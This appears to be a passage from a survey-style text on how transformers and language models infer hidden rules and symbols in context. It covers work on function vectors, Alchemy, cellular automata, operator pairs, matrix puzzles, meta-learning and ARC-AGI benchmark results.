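The tests with different words show that the signal for a rule is at least partly independent of the words in the examples, but it might still depend on the examples' format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* using seven relations between words, such as antonyms, synonyms and plurals. They presented each relation as English word pairs, word pairs in another language, and multiple-choice questions, and compared the function vectors in four Llama and Qwen models.

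For the same relation, function vectors from word pairs were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, even across different relations. A function vector for "antonym" taken from multiple-choice questions is therefore closer to representing "antonym, in a multiple-choice question" than "antonym" in general. The vectors still depended on the question type when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter, so the letters were not the cause.

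The researchers also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation, whatever the format. They called the sum of these outputs a *concept vector*. The two kinds of vector came from mostly different heads, and in all four models their top-ten lists had at most one head in common.

To compare their effects, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that mixed examples of antonyms and English-to-French translations. When one prompt ended with the word "salty", Llama-3.1-70B tended to translate it and gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which token gained the most probability when the researchers added an antonym vector.

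| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French word pairs | start of a French word for "sweet", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vectors encoded the format of the prompts they came from. The one from multiple-choice questions mostly made the model open a bracket, as it would before giving the letter of an option. Concept vectors had much the same effect whatever their source. But they had very little effect on prompts with no examples, and patching did not identify their heads as ones that drive the answer. The stability of concept vectors across formats is also unsurprising, since the researchers chose the heads for that property. The heads with the most stable representation of a relation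 are not the ones the model mainly relies on to perform the task, which is the more informative result.

Function vectors still transfer between formats to some extent. When Opiełka and colleagues patched single heads between formats in Llama-3.1-70B, the most effective heads were largely the same ones that mattered within a format. Patching one of them from multiple-choice questions into English word pairs raised the probability of the right answer by up to 23 percentage points, but the largest gain in the opposite direction was 2 points. Two vectors can therefore be almost at right angles and still share something that later layers can use, perhaps because the much larger differences in format dominate the similarity measure.

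These experiments tested relations between word meanings, so they are not direct evidence about ABA and ABB. But symbolic induction heads seem to be largely the same heads that produce function vectors, so their signal for "the first word comes next" probably also depends on how the examples are laid out. Wessel, like Yang and colleagues, always used short lines with the same separator. If the signal from those lines also worked in a table or a multiple-choice question, the variables would be closer to domain-agnostic than Opiełka and colleagues' results suggest.

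## Inferring hidden symbols and how they combine

In the ABA and ABB prompts, each variable was a position in a sequence, and the model only had to copy the right word. A rule is harder to find when it depends on features that aren't named in any example and on an operation that joins them. Suppose someone sorts objects by a secret rule and says only "yes" or "no" to each one. An object may or may not be red, round, large, striped, shiny, heavy, soft or hollow. The rule uses two of these eight features, joined by AND (the object has both), OR (it has at least one) or XOR (it has exactly one). The learner has to work out which features matter and how they combine, then apply the rule to a new object.

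### Counting the possible rules

There are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs of features and three operations, which makes 28 × 3 = 84 possible rules. Six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 rules and seven at most 2⁷ = 128, so a learner who must be able to identify any of the 84 needs at least seven examples. Seven would be enough only if each answer ruled out about half of the remaining rules. An object with four of the features is a good first example, because "yes" leaves 44 rules and "no" leaves 40. An object with only one feature is usually less informative, since "no" leaves 70.

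The minimum of seven applies when whoever picks the objects doesn't know the rule. A teacher who does know it can manage with fewer. Here the rule is "red OR round":

| Object | Answer | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | 84 |
| red, with no other feature | yes | 14: red OR, or red XOR, any other feature |
| round, with no other feature | yes | 2: red OR round, red XOR round |
| red and round | yes | 1: red OR round |

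After two examples, the learner knows the features but not the operation. A test could easily miss this gap because OR and XOR give different answers only for objects that are both red and round, which make up 64 of the 256 possible objects. A learner who wrongly settled on XOR would still classify 75% of all objects correctly.

### Finding the parts or learning the whole

A network might also learn a combination of two hidden symbols as a single unit, without ever identifying the two. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, found that this depends on the training prompts. Their hidden symbols were two numbers, a and b, which small transformers had to infer from pairs of x and y. The operation was always the same:

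y = b^(a^x) mod 59

Here "mod 59" means the remainder after division by 59. If a = 2, b = 6 and x = 3, then a^x is 8, and 6⁸ leaves a remainder of 4. Every value of a and of b occurred in training, but the researchers set aside a fifth of the pairs for testing.

Some models trained on prompts that gave examples of a^x, then of b^x, and then of the full formula. With a new pair of numbers, these models made far fewer errors on the first question about the full formula than models trained without such prompts. Probes could recover b and the intermediate result a^x from the models' middle layers. When the examples of a^x and b^x used different numbers from the later questions, models that had trained with only a few examples of the full formula failed completely, so they had evidently been combining the parts.

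Other models never received simple and combined examples in the same prompt. They also reached high accuracy on new pairs once they had several combined examples, but probes recovered much less information about the intermediate values. These models seem to have identified the combined function directly. Accuracy on new combinations therefore doesn't show whether a model found the hidden symbols.

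### Stones and potions

Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, used a task with more hidden structure, the 2021 benchmark Alchemy. Each game has eight stones, which sit at the corners of an invisible cube. A potion moves a stone along one edge, turning it into the stone at the next corner. The six potions form three pairs, such as red and green, and the two potions in a pair undo each other. These pairs are the same in every game, but the stones and the effects of the potions vary. Yellow might change only a stone's colour in one game and both its size and its roundness in another. The stones also have reward values, which follow a fixed pattern on the cube.

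The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with about 2 million parameters on 90% of 1,571 games and tested it on the rest. Each prompt listed examples from one game and ended with a question. They trained separate models for each of the three versions of the task.

| Version | What the examples show | What the question asks |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld potions | the effects of two pairs of potions | the effect of a potion from the third pair |
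| Composition | the effect of every potion on every stone it can change | the result of two to five potions in a row |
| Decomposition | the results of two to five potions in a row | the effect of one potion |

*Withheld potions.* Without the third pair, the examples split the cube into two halves of four stones each, and the missing potion always moves a stone to the other half. Saha and colleagues broke the model's accuracy into three factors:

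accuracy = P(a stone from this game) × P(the right half, given that) × P(the right stone, given both)

The model first learned to choose one of the game's eight stones out of the 108 possible ones. These eight form two halves of four, so guessing among them would give an accuracy of 1/2 × 1/4 = 12.5%. Next, the model used the rewards to find the neighbours of the starting stone. A stone has two neighbours in its own half and only one in the other, so the model chose the wrong half more often than before. But when it chose the right half, it now usually chose the right stone. It learned to choose the right half last, after about 320 passes through the training data.

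Saha and colleagues then hid the reward of the stone in the question, without retraining the model. Accuracy fell but stayed above 40%, and the order of the last two stages reversed: the model was now better at choosing the half than the exact stone. So it had learned more than one way to narrow down the answer. When they hid all the rewards, accuracy dropped below 10%.

The composition models learned to follow sequences of five potions about as quickly as sequences of two. Saha and colleagues suspect that the shape of the graph explains this. On a cube, the final corner depends only on the starting stone and the last potion used from each pair, so a model doesn't have to trace every move.

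Decomposition took longer to learn, and the delay grew with the number of potions in each example. The model soon limited its answers to the game's eight stones, but accuracy then stayed at 12.5% for a long time. Once it had learned which four stones a given potion can lead to, it quickly learned to choose the right one.

Composition and decomposition differ much as stated and inferred bindings do. In composition, the prompt gives each potion's effect, and the model can retrieve and combine these facts. In decomposition, no example shows the effect of a single potion. If a red potion and then a yellow one turn a small blue stone into a large pink one, either potion could have changed the size. The model has to compare several examples that share a potion to separate the potions' effects.

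This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not examine the model's internal mechanism. Prompt lengths also differed between versions, which may have affected how fast the models learned. The model could learn decomposition, since the successful runs eventually solved it at every length.

### Rules withheld from training

The test games in Alchemy were new, but they followed the same laws as the training games. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) ran a stricter experiment that withheld part of the rule itself. A two-layer transformer had to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change together in steps. A cell's next value was 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours were 1, and 0 otherwise. This rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells, and Gray hid one of them.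 If the hidden pattern was 111, for example, the model received no training signal for its predictions wherever 111 occurred.

The right output for 111 is 1, but the most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all lead to 0. Gray proved that several standard similarity-based methods must get the hidden entry wrong. The transformer had another source of information because it predicted four steps in a row. A wrong value for the hidden pattern caused errors in nearby cells at the next step, and training did penalize those errors.

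Gray considered the hidden entry recovered if a training run reached at least 70% accuracy on it. After 50 passes through the data, only 8 of 80 runs had recovered it. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on the six patterns that no run had recovered before. For a related rule over five cells, all ten runs succeeded when the model's predicted probabilities at each step became its input for the next, but none did when the model predicted only one step.

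"Never seen" therefore applies only to the hidden output. Gray confirmed that two steps of the automaton contain enough information to determine it. The experiment shows that a model can learn a missing part of a rule from its consequences during training, but this took many passes through 20,000 examples, so it is not evidence that a model can do the same from a few examples in a prompt.

*Pairs of operators.* Gray's second experiment is closer to the problem of hidden symbols. The model receives five numbers between 0 and 63, called a, b, c, d and u. Two unknown operators, ○ and □, connect the first four:

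(a ○ b) □ c = d

The model has to name both operators and work out (a ○ b) □ u. It chooses from seven operators that act on binary digits: XOR, OR, AND, NOR and NAND (the opposites of OR and AND), shift left and shift right. Suppose the numbers are 12, 9, 6, 7 and 8:

```
12 XOR 9  =  1100 XOR 1001  =  0101  =  5
 5 OR  6  =  0101 OR  0110  =  0111  =  7
 5 OR  8  =  0101 OR  1000  =  1101  =  13
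```

XOR followed by OR turns the first three numbers into 7, and no other pair does. The final answer is therefore 13.

For each of the 49 ordered pairs of operators, Gray trained models on the other 48 and tested them on the missing pair. The models scored 88–94% on familiar pairs and an average of 41.8% on missing ones, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2%. The best of three simpler statistical methods averaged 4.3%. Accuracy fell sharply when the models gave only the operators' names, without writing out the calculation.

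| Missing pair | With the calculation | Names only |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2% | 29.1% |
| AND, then shift left | 55.3% | 14.5% |
| NAND, then OR | 54.4% | 33.3% |
| Shift right, then XOR | 28.2% | 6.1% |

Gray tested whether the model infers each operator from the right numbers. In 200 problems with the missing pair XOR and OR, Gray replaced either c and d with numbers that fitted a different second operator, or a and b with numbers that fitted a different first one. The model named the new operator correctly 77–100% of the time, depending on the operator. When only a and b changed, it kept the original second operator in 94–100% of cases. Random changes to u, which carries no information about the operators, altered the model's choice of operator at most 3% of the time. The model therefore treats the two operators as separate variables, each with its own value.

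The hardest pairs combine closely related operators, such as OR with AND or NAND with NOR, whose outputs often agree. Shift right is also hard because it discards the last binary digit, so different numbers give the same result. Gray attributes the low scores to a lack of evidence in the training pairs, but the training data contained enough evidence for a comparison program to score at least 99.2% on seven representative pairs. The program estimated a table for each operator from the training problems and then tried every pair. On OR followed by AND, it scored 100%, while the transformer scored 12.3%. The program had a built-in assumption that each operator works the same way in every pair, which the transformer had to learn.

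### Matrix puzzles

Raven's progressive matrices, a type of intelligence test, require a separate rule for each attribute. A puzzle has three rows of three panels, with the last panel missing. In the version that Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues, in *Towards Learning to Reason*, used, each panel contains one object with a shape, a size and a colour. Each attribute follows one of four rules:

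- *constant*: the value stays the same along a row;
- *progression*: it rises or falls by 1 or 2 at each step;
- *distribute three*: every row contains the same three values in a different order;
- *arithmetic*: the third value is the sum or difference of the first two.

The researchers turned the attributes into numbers and gave them to GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B in 2024. Both models are now far out of date. In one puzzle, the colours were:

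```
8  2  6
1  0  1
8  7  ?
```

The answer is 1, because the third number in each row is the first minus the second. GPT-4 answered 6, which continues the last row as a countdown but ignores the other two rows. The researchers analysed 68 of GPT-4's errors, and 32 fitted a rule that the model could have inferred from only part of the matrix.

The table shows how often the models predicted the right value when each attribute had its own prompt and when all three shared one.

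| Rule | GPT-4, separate | GPT-4, together | Llama-3 70B, separate | Llama-3 70B, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progression | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Distribute three | 99.5% | 91.6% | 96.6% | 99.3% |
| Arithmetic | 73.6% | 27.1% | 45.0% | 31.0% |

Hersche and colleagues compared these models with ARLC, a system that binds long vectors in the tradition of Smolensky and Plate. It represents the number 5 by binding together five copies of a random vector z, written z⁵. Binding two numbers then adds them, since z² ⊗ z³ = z⁵, and unbinding subtracts. Every rule in these puzzles can be written as a series of additions and subtractions, and training determines which panels go into the series. To choose a rule for a new puzzle, ARLC tests all its learned rules on the first two rows and gives the most weight to those that predict the rows best.

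ARLC, which has 480 learned parameters, solved 98.4% of whole puzzles, compared with 93.2% for GPT-4 and 85.0% for Llama. On arithmetic with ten numbers in a row and values up to 1,000, ARLC averaged 95.3%, while GPT-4 scored 8.4% and Llama 0.4%.

This is good evidence for exact binding when the designer knows which operations a task needs. ARLC had addition and subtraction built in and trained on puzzles of this kind, so it did not have to discover which kinds of operation to consider, while the language models had no such preparation. Their errors on the long rows could also be mistakes in adding large numbers rather than in finding the rule.

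Transformers trained specifically on such puzzles can also have difficulty. On a symbolic version, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Compositional Learning via Sparse Coding Transformer*, report 58.1% for a standard four-layer transformer and 76.3% for their own design, which sets small attention weights to zero and reuses the weights from the solved rows in the unsolved one. In a smaller test, they trained one-layer models on one way of arranging shapes and tested them on another, and the standard model produced a blurred average of the panels. This failure is weak evidence about language models, because the missing panel entered the network as zeros, which made all its attention scores equal, so softmax weighted every panel the same.

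### Learning how to infer rules

A designer can build the right operations into a network, as with ARLC, or let the network practise finding them. *Meta-learning* takes the second approach. Ordinary training fits a network to one task. In meta-learning, the network works through many small tasks, each with its own examples D and questions x, and learns to answer from the examples:

answer = f(x, D)

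After training, the network can handle a new task by in-context learning alone.

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used this method to improve compositionality, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. Their network practised on small invented languages. One task might look like this:

```
wif      → green
zup      → blue
wif mip  → green green
zup mip  → ?
```

The answer is "blue blue", because "mip" means "do it twice". In the next task, "mip" might be a colour, so memorising its meaning would not help. The network has to infer which words stand for colours, which stand for operations, and how they combine. People do not always follow the rules in such tasks, and networks trained this way matched the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models did.

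In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) conclude from results like these that three human abilities are no longer good evidence that the mind works by manipulating symbols: combining ideas, producing new ones without limit, and learning from few examples. Much of the case for symbols in the mind rests on these abilities, but neural networks now have similar ones. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Griffiths and colleagues still consider symbolic systems useful for describing the problems that minds have to solve. Taylor Webb, one of the co-authors, had earlier argued from his memory network that human-like abstraction requires a capacity for variable binding.

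The most direct reply from a defender of symbols is that these networks may have succeeded by learning to implement symbols, which would support the older view. Griffiths and colleagues accept that a better understanding of the networks' mechanisms could show this. The order tags and symbol abstraction heads in language models are some evidence for this, though both are only approximately symbolic.

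Another reply is that these abilities depend on symbolic systems. The networks trained on language, computer code and mathematics, which are all products of such systems, and in meta-learning the researchers write the grammars that the network practises on. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but point out that people also grow up surrounded by symbolic systems. But a child learns language from an estimated 10 to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions of tokens, and models trained on as little as a child hears perform much worse.

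Fodor and Pylyshyn could also answer that meta-learning produces systematic behaviour without guaranteeing it. But if a network can learn to behave systematically, people may learn to as well, so their systematic behaviour does not show that they have a built-in system of symbols.

### ARC-AGI

The puzzles in ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by François Chollet, involve many more kinds of hidden rule. In the first two versions, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games that come without instructions or a stated goal.

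AI systems have now largely solved ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Yi-Chia Chen won that year's competition with a score of 91.25% on its private puzzles. Three other teams also passed 85%. The winning score in 2025 was 24.03%.

One way to solve these puzzles is to search for a program that reproduces the examples. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. In this system, several copies of a language model write and test programs separately, and another process then inspects and revises their solutions. The system's score is strong evidence that AI systems can infer hidden rules, but weaker evidence about binding inside the network, because the computer that runs the program binds the variables in ordinary memory.

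In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger searched for programs without a neural network. They evolved the programs, using hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search, and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 30 seconds of processor time on each. The gap between this score and Frieder's suggests that the language model helps a great deal by proposing better programs, although the two systems were tested on different sets of puzzles and had very different amounts of computing power.

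None of these scores comes from a language model that answers in one pass, without written reasoning. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer that comes closer, since it produces the new grid directly, one token at a time. But it first trains from scratch on the puzzles' own examples and learns a separate vector for each puzzle, so the rule is stored in the weights and that vector rather than only in temporary activity. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The model is too small for these scores to show what a large model could do in one pass.

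*Long written reasoning.* Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a model gains from reasoning at length and keeping the results. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) compares two ways of running the same model. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, which is compressed when it gets too long.

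| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model had only its notes, its score clearly improved with more reasoning. It scored nearly 100% at all four reasoning levels when its earlier reasoning was available. ARC Prize reports that the model described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the current state. In effect, it named hidden variables and wrote down their values. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the game levels.

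Newer models show the same gap. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when it kept its reasoning and 70.3% in the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. The weights are the same in both setups, so the model apparently can infer the rules but has trouble continuing to use them when it loses the reasoning that led to them.
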